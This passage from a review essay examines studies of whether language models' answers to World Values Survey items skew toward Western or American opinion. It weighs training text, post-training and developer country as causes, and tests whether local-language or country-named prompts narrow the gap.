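The models only had to choose between two letters, so none of these results measure conduct. Didenko and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring it by varying the model's role. Models made secular or freedom-oriented choices much less often when they acted for a user than when they judged someone else. A model's position on the map may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when it writes an email, gives advice or makes a decision for someone.

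### Do the axes mean the same in every country?

Comparing models with countries on the map also requires the axes to measure the same values everywhere. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, Alemán and Woods (2016) warned that the scores are comparable only among a few advanced post-industrial democracies. They also found little evidence that people's answers reflect the two underlying orientations at all.

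Statisticians call the disputed property measurement invariance. Its weakest form requires only that the same items group together in every country, though the strength of the links can vary. If people who approve of divorce also tend to approve of gender equality in Germany but not in Pakistan, an index that adds the two items may measure different things in the two countries.

Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that Alemán and Woods' test covered only four of ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones, but applied it to a newer index that Welzel developed from the map's self-expression axis. The index's twelve items cover autonomy, gender equality, people's say in public affairs, and "choice", the acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

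The index failed even the weakest requirement. In every zone, at least one item had a weak, statistically insignificant or negative relationship with the value it was supposed to measure. The exception was Choice, which was comparable across all WVS countries under a somewhat less strict method.

Welzel and Inglehart had already replied to this kind of criticism in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that their indexes describe societies, so it doesn't matter if the items are only loosely related among individuals. Similarly, an exam total can combine mathematics and history even if students who are good at one are often bad at the other. They judged an index by how well it predicts other things about a country, and theirs are strongly related to economic development and the quality of institutions.

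Sokolov objects that averaging removes individual errors but not errors shared by a whole country. Suppose people in two countries have the same favorable opinion, with a true average of 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and those in the other avoid them, the observed averages could be close to 4 and 3. Such errors can also make unrelated items appear correlated across countries. The effect may be modest, though. Correcting for measurement error in choice weakened its correlation with willingness to fight for one's country only from −0.50 to −0.44.

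Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues offered another defense in a later paper, *Non-Invariance?* (2021). They argued that scales with fixed endpoints produce non-invariance by arithmetic alone. Suppose only 2 percent of people in a country accept homosexuality and 50 percent accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.14. In a country where half the people accept each, it could reach 1. A weak correlation in the first country therefore doesn't show that people there understand the questions differently.

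This explains weak relationships well, but it explains the negative ones that Sokolov found less well. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues called several of the key arguments conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel's group kept its position in *Against the Mainstream*, and the two sides still disagree about what a failed test means.

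The critics' findings make some comparisons between language models and countries safer than others. If the axes are comparable only among rich democracies, GPT-4o's closeness to Finland is better established than its distance of 4.10 units from Jordan. The large gap on homosexuality and abortion is harder to dismiss, because Sokolov found both items comparable everywhere. Comparing models with countries directly on those two items would avoid the axes, but they are also among the items that models most often refuse to answer.

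If Welzel and Inglehart are right that the values on the map exist mainly at the level of societies and appear only in averages of many people's answers, it isn't clear what a single respondent's position means. A model that gives one answer per question is much more like a single respondent than a society, so their defense of the map as a way to compare countries doesn't justify placing a model on it.

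The scenario study provides some indirect evidence on whether the items belong together in models. The researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity, to push the models' choices along one axis at a time. For each unit that a model moved along the intended axis, it also moved between 0.72 and 0.81 units along the other. National averages on the two axes are also correlated, at 0.47, but this figure is not directly comparable with the steering ratio. In these three small models, at least, secular and self-expressive answers seem to largely go together, so the models' two coordinates may contain less separate information than the map suggests.

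## Where does the skew come from?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why models' default answers resemble those of people in Western countries. Each makes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong:

| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training text, most of it in English | The skew is already there before post-training, and models match people better where there is more text in their language |
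| Post-training on human feedback and written principles | The skew appears or grows when a developer turns a text predictor into a chatbot |
| The developer's home country | Chinese models match Chinese people best, and American models match Americans |

These causes can also combine. A Chinese company that trains on English web pages and borrows American post-training methods would probably produce a Western-leaning model, whatever its staff believe.

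### English text, much of it American

The training text is skewed toward English, and toward American English in particular. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite English shares of about 93 percent for GPT-3 and 90 percent for Meta's Llama 2, while English makes up only 50 to 60 percent of the web. They also compared how often American and British forms, such as spellings in -ize and -ise, appear in six public collections of training text. Across the 1,813 pairs they checked, American forms were more common in all six collections. In C4, a large collection of web pages, 75 percent of the spellings were American.

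Spelling shows which kind of English someone writes, but not their views on subjects such as divorce, and many people outside the United States use American spelling. To show that the text affects a model's values, a study would need to find a link between the amount of text and how closely the model's answers match survey answers.

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test whether a model's errors about a country's values are related to how much of the web is in that country's language. The researchers chose 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Ethiopia and Amharic. They put 94 WVS questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in each language and told the model to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average. They then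 compared each pair's error rate with the logarithm of the language's share of websites.

The share of websites accounted for 44 percent of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. But with only 21 pairs, the 95 percent interval around the 44 percent figure is wide, from about 10 to 72 percent.

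The error rule probably exaggerates the relationship. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 counts as an error if the national average is 2, because it is off by half the average. An answer of 5 doesn't count as an error if the average is 8, even though it is off by three points. Countries where most people call an act "never justifiable" have averages close to 1, so even small differences count as errors there. Ethical values were one of three topics on which the languages with little text did noticeably worse.

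Those languages also include Amharic, Burmese, Hausa and Shona, whose speakers mostly live in poor countries, so the result could partly reflect wealth. Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin, which had a very high error rate for a language with so many websites. When they compared questionnaires, they also found that 18 questions were missing from the Chinese survey. They used country prompting, so the result doesn't measure default answers.

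*DiSCo* (2026), a newer test, does use default choices. It had six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4 Nano, choose between answers representing 12 cultures, without telling them anything about the user. Equal treatment would give each culture about 8 percent of the choices, but British answers got 18 percent and American answers 17 percent. The pattern was similar in all six models, which the researchers take as a sign that unbalanced training data is the cause. The similarity makes it unlikely that the skew comes from something specific to one company. But companies also share post-training methods, and the test included no models from before post-training, so those methods could also be the cause.

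The text explanation also has to account for GPT-4o's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is closer to Finland than to the United States. One possible reason is that the people who write most online text are probably better educated and less religious than the average American. A model that absorbed their views could easily be more secular and tolerant than the American public.

Talkie, the model trained on old books, sits in an unusual position on the map. This is the most direct evidence that training text affects where a model falls, although Talkie's chat training could also explain its position.

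### From base model to chatbot

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. In post-training, developers first show it examples of good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then people, or another model following written principles, compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If post-training causes the skew, a chatbot should be more skewed than the base model it was made from.

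The early comparison of this kind is *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), which covered nine open models and used GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of Pew and WVS questions. For each model, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options with the answers of people in each country. These are the results for Llama and Llama Chat, where a positive number means that the model agreed more with Americans than with people in the other country:

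| Americans compared with people in | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% | +6.0 |

The other models changed in similar ways. Before post-training, they all agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they all agreed more with Americans. The researchers conclude that similarity to American opinion rose. But the figures in the table are differences between countries, so they would also increase if agreement with Americans stayed the same and agreement with everyone else fell.

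Base models are also an awkward starting point for comparisons with chatbots. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from a US census survey to a range of models. After correction for the order of the options, the models' answers were much closer to an even spread over all the options than to the answers of any human population examined. Post-training made the answers less even, but generally no closer to those of Americans. The census questions are about people's circumstances, so the results reveal little about values.

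Consider an invented question with four options. People in both countries choose the first option most often, but people in Country B agree with one another more:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | | |
| Country B | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | | |
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
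| Chat model | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's answers to match a country's. Both countries favor the same answer, and the model switches from being closer to A to being closer to B only because post-training gives it a strong preference where it had no clear one. A similar effect could have contributed to the switch from Nigerians to Americans. To rule it out, researchers could compare which option each model prefers, or adjust the models' answers to the same spread before measuring the distances.

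Two studies of questions that have no survey answers for comparison agree with the opinion data. For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, and asked them in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, the American answer would be right by coincidence 26 percent of the time, but on average it appeared in 50 percent of the models' replies. In every model family they compared, this excess was larger after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

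This increase occurred because tuned models tend to list answers for several countries, usually including the United States. The rise in American answers correlated at .95 with the rise in the number of answers per question. Listing several answers can't produce the skew in WVS comparisons, because a survey prompt allows only one. The questions were also about facts rather than values.

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models about topics such as family life and food and told them to choose the place themselves. The models mostly picked countries where people speak the language of the question. Among the other countries, five of the eight models picked Japan most often, ahead of the United States. Such preferences first appeared clearly after supervised fine-tuning, not in the base models. This is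 useful evidence about when preferences emerge in training, but a model that picks Japan as an example does not necessarily answer like Japanese people. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were much less like those of Japanese people than those of Americans.

Post-training may affect a model's values, because the data used for it favors American English. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms outnumbered British ones in all 21 public post-training datasets they examined, and made up 87 percent in the data on safety preferences. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that most of its alignment data was in English and that it had designed and tested its safety measures mainly from an American point of view.

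In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets for any cultural content, such as holidays, customs or local history. They found it in 65 percent of the pretraining documents, 12 percent of the fine-tuning prompts, 18 percent of the prompts for preference training and less than 1 percent of those for reasoning. They argue that later training therefore gives models few chances to learn about different cultures.

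The drop is probably smaller than it looks. The pretraining sample had 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so it was far more international than the text most models are trained on. The labeling model labeled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. More importantly, training data can change a model's values without mentioning a culture. If raters consistently prefer replies that are tolerant and avoid condemning people, the model may learn to call homosexuality justifiable even if no training question mentions Sweden or Egypt.

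### Chinese companies, American answers

The developer's home country is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can compare models from different countries. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues compared ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with ten American ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They used the WVS's 19 moral-judgment items and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered both surveys 20 times in each condition.

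The WVS answers came from 2,808 people in China and 2,357 in the United States. Just over 500 people in each country answered the other questionnaire. The researchers rescaled every set of answers to have the same average and spread, so that a general habit of giving high ratings wouldn't affect the comparison. They measured how similar each person's pattern of answers was to each model's on a scale from −1 to 1.

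All 20 models were closer on average to Americans than to Chinese people. In a regression on the WVS data, similarity was .30 lower for Chinese people than for Americans. The interaction between the person's nationality and the model's origin had a coefficient of .03. Given how the regression coded these variables, the gap was about .315 for American models and .285 for Chinese ones, so coming from China reduced the lean toward Americans by roughly a tenth. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant.

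Five models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie, refused some WVS items completely, which left 15 models in that analysis. The five excluded models may be those with the strictest safety training.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* covers only two nationalities, so it can't show that the models are specifically American. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese people's answers have little in common with those of most other countries in their comparison, so a model with middling answers would tend to be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. But this doesn't support the home-country explanation. If Chinese companies passed on Chinese values, their models should match Chinese people well, however unusual those people's answers are.

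The item on homosexuality contributed more to the gap than any other WVS item, though removing it closed only about a tenth of the gap. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what their origin would suggest. On the other questionnaire, removing the statements about care closed about a third of the gap. Americans and the models gave these statements high ratings, while Chinese participants gave them average ones. The researchers point out that developers commonly train chatbots to be "harmless", which is close to what the questionnaire means by care. Post-training could therefore push models' answers toward those of Americans without anyone intending it.

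*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, by Czolgowski and Iyasele, adds a Polish model but rests on a single item, the importance of God in one's life. Three models answered it 100 times for each of 63 invented people, described by country, sex, age and education. Poland did not take part in wave 7, so Slovakia stands in for it. These are the average Wasserstein distances between the models' answers and those of real people with the same characteristics:

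| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model fits its own country best, and Qwen, the Chinese model, fits Chinese people worst. It mostly answered 7 or 8 out of 10 even when the prompt described someone from China, where the average answer is 2.8 and half the respondents chose 1.

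One of the Gemma results can't be right as described. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone, whatever the country. For Chinese people, an answer of 7 would be at least 4.2 points too high on average, or 0.47 on the rescaled measure, but the table gives 0.199. Either Gemma did adapt its answers to China or that figure is wrong.

Qwen's result could reflect its size rather than its origin. It had 4 billion parameters, about a third as many as each of the other two models, and larger models generally match survey answers better. Every prompt also named a country, so these aren't the models' default answers.

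The study's second experiment is more informative about causes because it changes the training. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on answers from the five American groups it had portrayed least accurately, using only WVS questions unrelated to religion. Less than 15 minutes of training reduced the average distance on the God item for those groups by 16.8 percent. Afterwards, the five groups that Bielik portrayed least accurately were all made up of elderly Chinese people. A small amount of additional training can evidently move a model toward one population, sometimes at another's expense.

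Developers seem to influence how models judge countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked seven base models and the chatbots made from them which country had acted more justifiably. Most of the base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model toward China if its developer was Chinese and away from China if its developer was Western. Qwen 2.5, for example, went from neutral to favoring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

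Six out of seven could easily be chance (p = .125), and a second test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger but still modest evidence (p = .032). Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that multiple-choice questions didn't bring out.

Qwen 2.5 shows that taking a country's side is different from sharing its people's values. The chatbot that strongly favored China had 7 billion parameters, and Nguyen and Ahmad placed a model of the same family and size well inside the self-expression half of the map. A company or government may care how a model discusses Taiwan without caring, or even knowing, how it answers questions about trust or divorce.

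### Do Arabic and Chinese models disprove the text explanation?

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad argue that their results are evidence against training text as the cause. They reason that if text determined a model's values, training a model for a particular culture should move it toward that culture. But the three Qwen2.5 models, which learned from a lot of Chinese text, all landed in the self-expression half of the map. AceGPT-7B, the Arabic model, refused an item and so had no position. When the researchers filled in a middling answer as an illustration, the model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They conclude that the Western lean may have less to do with the text than with asking ten questions in English.

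AceGPT is a weak test of whether the skew comes from the training text, because its developers started from Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English, and fine-tuned it partly on Arabic answers written by GPT-4. Nguyen and Ahmad didn't compare it with Llama 2, so they couldn't tell whether the Arabic training changed its values. Even the illustrative position they gave AceGPT isn't clearly evidence against the text as the source. At 0.5 on the horizontal axis, it was less self-expressive than all ten models with a real position, which is in the direction of most Arab countries, although its secular answers put it further from them on the other axis.

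The Qwen models are a better test, but they were also trained on English, and Alibaba doesn't publish the proportions. The two smallest were the most secular of the ten models, which would fit China's low religiosity. But the larger one was on the traditional side, and the newer Qwen3-4B gave very religious answers for Chinese people, so there is no consistent Chinese influence on the models' answers about religion.

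Training on other models' output, known as distillation, could also make models from different countries alike. It is cheaper than collecting human-written examples, and the smaller model may pick up the larger one's values along with its skills. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek distilled GPT models, but this is unproven. Haslett and colleagues point out that distillation could explain only how the skew spreads, not how the first models acquired it.

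A text's language is also a poor guide to its cultural content. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which training on English data with Japanese moral norms matched Japanese morality better than training on Japanese-language data with Western norms. Translated web pages and chatbot answers may therefore add Arabic or Chinese text to training data without adding many Arab or Chinese opinions.

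This could help explain a finding that is harder than the AceGPT result to attribute to the language of the training text. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, earlier work by Naous and colleagues found that even models trained only on Arabic favored Western cultural references when prompted in Arabic. Naous and Xu followed this up in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, using more than 58,000 names and other items linked to Arab or Western culture. They looked for causes in how often the items occur in training text and in differences between Arabic and English. A preference for Western cultural references isn't the same as Western values, but it shows that the language of the training text can't be the only thing that matters.

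English prompts remain a confound in Nguyen and Ahmad's results, since a model might answer more like Chinese people if the questionnaire were in Chinese. But English prompts can't explain the whole skew. In the main comparison by Haslett and colleagues, the models answered in Chinese for the comparison with Chinese people and were still closer to Americans.

### How strong is the case for each cause?

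The evidence is strongest for post-training, because a base model and the chatbot made from it share most of their original training text. It is well established that post-training changes which populations a model's answers resemble. In the nine models tested in 2024, it shifted answers toward those of Americans relative to Nigerians, although part of that shift may come from chatbots giving more decided answers. Training for harmlessness and tolerance is a plausible but unproven explanation.

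Training text is certainly imbalanced, and this very likely affects a model's values, since a base model has nothing else to learn from. Researchers haven't established how much of the skew it explains. The correlations with web content come from country prompting and overlap with national wealth, and results from the Arabic and Chinese models are too mixed to settle the question either way.

The developer's home country has little effect on how a model answers survey questions about values, at least for Chinese and American companies, but it may well affect which side the model takes in disputes between countries.

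To separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training, researchers would need base models that differ only in their text. They would put all of them through the same post-training and compare each model with several dozen countries before and after. Nobody appears to have done this, or the simpler test of calculating the correlation with cultural distance from the United States for a base model and its chatbot. The simpler test would cost little, because several companies publish both versions of their models and the survey data are free.

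## Does asking in another language, or as a citizen of another country, close the gap?

Most of the default answers discussed so far come from English prompts. Someone in Cairo or São Paulo will probably write to a chatbot in Arabic or Portuguese, and may also mention where they live. If either the language or the stated location led models to answer like people there, the skew toward Western opinion would matter much less.

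### Asking in the local language

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tests both cues on ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers asked the models 63 questions, 39 from the WVS and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire, in 11 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Hindi with India. Native speakers checked the prompts, and each model answered every question 12 times.

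The researchers had to exclude prompts that didn't say who was answering, because the models kept switching between answering as a person and as a machine. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The remaining prompts asked how "a human" would answer, in the local language, or how a person from a named country would answer, in the local language or English.

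For each country, the researchers correlated the models' answers with people's average answers across 23 WVS items:

| Country | Local language, no country named | English, answering as a person from the country | The same English answers compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | .84 | .92 | .79 |
| United States | .82 | .87 | .87 |
| Germany | .76 | .85 | .82 |
| Japan | .74 | .74 | .79 |
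| Egypt | .26 | .48 | .47 |
| Russia | .23 | .46 | .65 |
| China | .38 | .43 | .75 |
| Iran | .30 | .42 | .65 |
| Brazil | .36 | .40 | .76 |
| Turkey | .28 | .32 | .72 |
| India | .25 | .20 | .72 |

The average match was .47 when the prompt only used the local language, .55 when it named the country in English, and .57 when it named the country in the local language. Using the local language therefore added only .02 once the prompt named the country.

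Under every kind of prompt, the models' answers were closest on average to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When asked in Arabic, with no country named, the models gave answers that correlated at .69 with Americans' and .26 with Egyptians'. Even when they answered as people from another country, they resembled Americans more than that country's people in seven cases out of ten. In the worst case, India, the models came much closer to Indians when they answered as Arabs (.57) than when they answered as Indians (.20).

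Japan is unexpectedly among the best matches, but Japanese people's answers to these items correlate strongly with those of the other three populations, so a model could match Japan well without knowing much about it. The Egyptian figures are less reliable than the rest because interviewers in Egypt didn't ask four of the 23 items, including the one on homosexuality.

Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a country did, but the changes had little to do with how people in those countries differ. The correlation between models and people across the 11 countries, calculated for each item and then averaged, was .23 for language alone and .44 for naming the country in English. Some of the changes may come from the survey's official translations. The German version of the item on casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version to sex outside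 marriage.

A model's skill in a language doesn't reliably help either. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Gemma in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They told each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, without saying where. Another model counted how many of the imagined respondents were for and against, and the researchers compared these shares with survey data. In all four languages, Gemma models that scored higher on language tests matched the speakers' values more closely. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the higher-scoring models matched less closely. With only three models in each family, though, a single unusual one could create or hide a trend.

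In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to the Dutch, and in Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes. In Portuguese, none were closer to Americans than to people in Portugal and Brazil. This conflicts with *LLMs and Cultural Values*, where answers in Portuguese correlated at .73 with Americans' and at only .36 with Brazilians'. Imagining a group of respondents is a different task from giving one answer, so the Portuguese result may depend on the method.

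The strongest predictor of a cultural match was how consistently a model answered repeated questions. This is partly because random variation lowers any correlation. If two sets of a model's answers correlate at .4, one set can't be expected to correlate above √.4, or about .63, with a population's opinions, even if the model's average answers match them perfectly. An inconsistent model can therefore look culturally biased when its answers are mostly noisy.

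### Naming the country

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues repeated their test of the map's ten items with country prompting. The new prompts described "an average human being" born and living in a particular country, and the team again varied the wording. These are the average distances from the 107 countries, in map units:

| Model | Default answers | Country prompting | Countries that improved |
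|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Country prompting helped the three newest models most, but a considerable distance remained.

The averages also don't show that the distance fell for some countries and rose for others. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o also ended up more than two units from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which, like Finland, had been close to its default position.

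Naming Finland moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.2 units, even though its default answers were already almost exactly where Finns are. One explanation is that the model adjusts for how Finns differ from the average human being without accounting for how Finnish its defaults already are, and so overshoots.

Scoring single answers may add to the problem, because one answer summarizes some countries better than others. If 95 percent of people in one country rate homosexuality as 1 and the rest average 5, the country's average is 1.2, and a model that gives the most common answer misses it by only 0.2. If 40 percent of people in another country choose 10 and the rest average 6, the average is 7.6, and the most common answer misses it by 2.4. A model that gives every country's most common answer will therefore look accurate where people agree and exaggerated where they don't. In the earlier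 worked example, this effect produced a shift of about 0.8 units on the horizontal axis, so it could explain part of Finland's result but probably not all.

Naming a country in the prompt can increase GPT-4o's distance from it even when the model's default position is not close to that country. For Taiwan, the distance rose from 2.40 units to 3.94.

Newer models do better when they estimate percentages for a whole population. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, posted in September 2026, compared such estimates from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus with the latest survey positions of 40 countries. Its map has a smaller scale than the GPT study's. With no country named, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' positions. The average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map, so guessing the center every time would have been more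 accurate. Naming the country cut the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

That is a reduction of 61 to 71 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o in the older study. The models have improved, but the format may matter as much, because percentages avoid the problem of single answers. The new study also shows no general exaggeration of the differences between countries. Claude placed countries too close together on the traditional–secular axis, with about two thirds of the real spread. However, the 40 countries leave out Finland and the other three European countries that GPT-4o got so wrong. Results for Taiwan, which is included, were again among the least accurate.

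### Playing a citizen or predicting one

The wording of the prompt makes a difference even when the country stays the same. In their July 2026 test of 101 questions and 13 pairs of a language and a country, Wedgwood and colleagues compared a prompt that only used the local language with the three ways of naming a country described earlier. The table gives the average reduction in distance from people's answers compared with the default English answers, so a negative number means that the model moved away from them:

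| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a citizen | Predict a citizen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in another language did not help close the gap for three of the four models, as with older models. Asking a model to predict how people in a country would answer worked best for every model except Claude, for which the wording of the country cue made little difference. An Egyptian user who mentions Egypt therefore gets answers only slightly closer to those of Egyptians, although the same model may predict Egyptians' answers quite well. That isn't necessarily a fault, because people who mention their country don't always want its majority opinion.

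The best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. That fraction understates the improvement, because distances based on single answers can't fall to zero. If the smallest possible distance were 0.20 on average, the prompt would have achieved about half of the possible reduction.

The gains depended heavily on the subject. On religion and science, GPT-5.4's predictions moved 0.187 closer to people's answers, far more than on any other subject. Models did worst on trust in institutions, corruption and the fairness of elections. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not predict the unusually high trust reported in China.

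Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models made for speakers of particular languages. Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, moved slightly away from people's answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when it had to predict them (−0.022), whereas GPT-5.4 moved closer. This shows that a local model isn't automatically a better guide to local opinion, but it is little evidence of whether Arabic training helps, because Jais is probably much smaller than GPT-5.4.

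### Inventing the citizen

A prompt can also describe a whole person. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) defined ten characteristics, such as religiosity, national pride and trust, each with several levels. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B write a profile for each of the 93,312 possible combinations, with a name, a job and a plausible country. A model then answered the map's ten questions as each person.

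Without a persona, the model's answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. With personas, they covered a much larger area than countries do. A model can evidently give answers far from its default if the prompt supplies the values. But the test is close to circular, because a profile of a happy, trusting person practically dictates the answers on happiness and trust. It doesn't show whether the model can identify which profiles fit Egyptians.

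The researchers used each combination of the characteristics they specified exactly once, so devout characters were as common as those at any other level of religiosity. They let the model choose each character's country, and it still chose the United States most often. Most of the other characters came from elsewhere in North America or from Europe.

### Does the remaining error grow with distance from the United States?

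A direct test would correlate each country's error under country prompting with its position on the American scale. None of the studies in this section reports that correlation, but their results give some idea of what it might be.

Six of the 11 countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values* have distances given earlier: the United States itself, Germany, India, Japan, China and Egypt. Across these six, the rank correlation between cultural distance and the match under English country prompting is −.60, or −.30 without the United States. With so few countries, neither figure is clearly different from zero. India weakens the pattern most, because it is culturally closer to the United States than Japan is but has by far the worst match.

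The gradient is harder to find on the Inglehart–Welzel map. GPT-4o portrayed Jordanians far more accurately than Finns. Among the 40 countries in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Iran had the smallest average error (0.09) and Thailand had the largest (0.40), followed by other countries in East and Southeast Asia. Yet in the 23-item comparison, Iranians answer much like Egyptians, and Japanese people answer much like Americans.

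The map is probably too favorable a test, because it depends heavily on religion and sexual morality, the subjects on which naming a country helps models most. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, too, the models followed differences between countries best on casual sex, sex before marriage and the importance of religion. On the importance of politics, their answers correlated negatively with people's answers. Iran and Jordan may be easy to place on the map because their religiosity is well known, even if the models would do badly on Iranians' views of politics.

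Even so, three of the four newest models placed countries too far toward self-expression. The average shift was 0.118 units for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.085 for GPT-5.5 and 0.043 for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash had no such bias. A much smaller version of the default lean can therefore remain in answers that are otherwise fairly accurate.

Other evidence suggests that wealth or familiarity may describe the remaining error better than distance from the United States. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* found that most models portray rich countries more accurately. Tao and colleagues published GPT-4o's remaining distance from every country on their map, which would make the two explanations easy to compare.

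### Knowing a culture and defaulting to another

If naming a country improves a model's answers, the model must already have had some relevant knowledge that it wasn't using. In *The Culture Within* (October 2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues looked for that knowledge inside three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. They used 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a birthday guest hands the host a wrapped present, and the Indonesian custom is to open it later. The models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether it followed the local custom.

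When no country was named, the models' advice fit the customs of five English-speaking countries more often than those of the rest, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the model. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from the models defaulting to the customs of English-speaking countries, and the rest probably reflects what the models don't know. The customs came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website. If its profiles focus on customs that would surprise English-speaking readers, the gap with no country named may look larger than it is.

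Arif and colleagues then compared each model's internal state (the numbers that represent the text as the model processes it) just before the answer began, with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, as if an American setting were already the default. Across the 75 countries, the more a name changed the internal state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of .49 to .65.

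This is stronger evidence of a specifically American default than the survey results, but it concerns customs. A model could assume that a birthday party takes place in the United States and still answer questions about religion more like a Finn than an American.

The researchers also averaged the models' internal states for each country and measured the distances between these averages. Across the 43 countries with WVS data, the correlation between these internal distances and the distances between people's survey answers was .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen. Countries whose people hold similar values tend to be close together inside the models, but survey distances account for only 8 to 27 percent of the variation in internal distances. Each country also had its own set of situations, so some of the internal distance may reflect what the situations were about.

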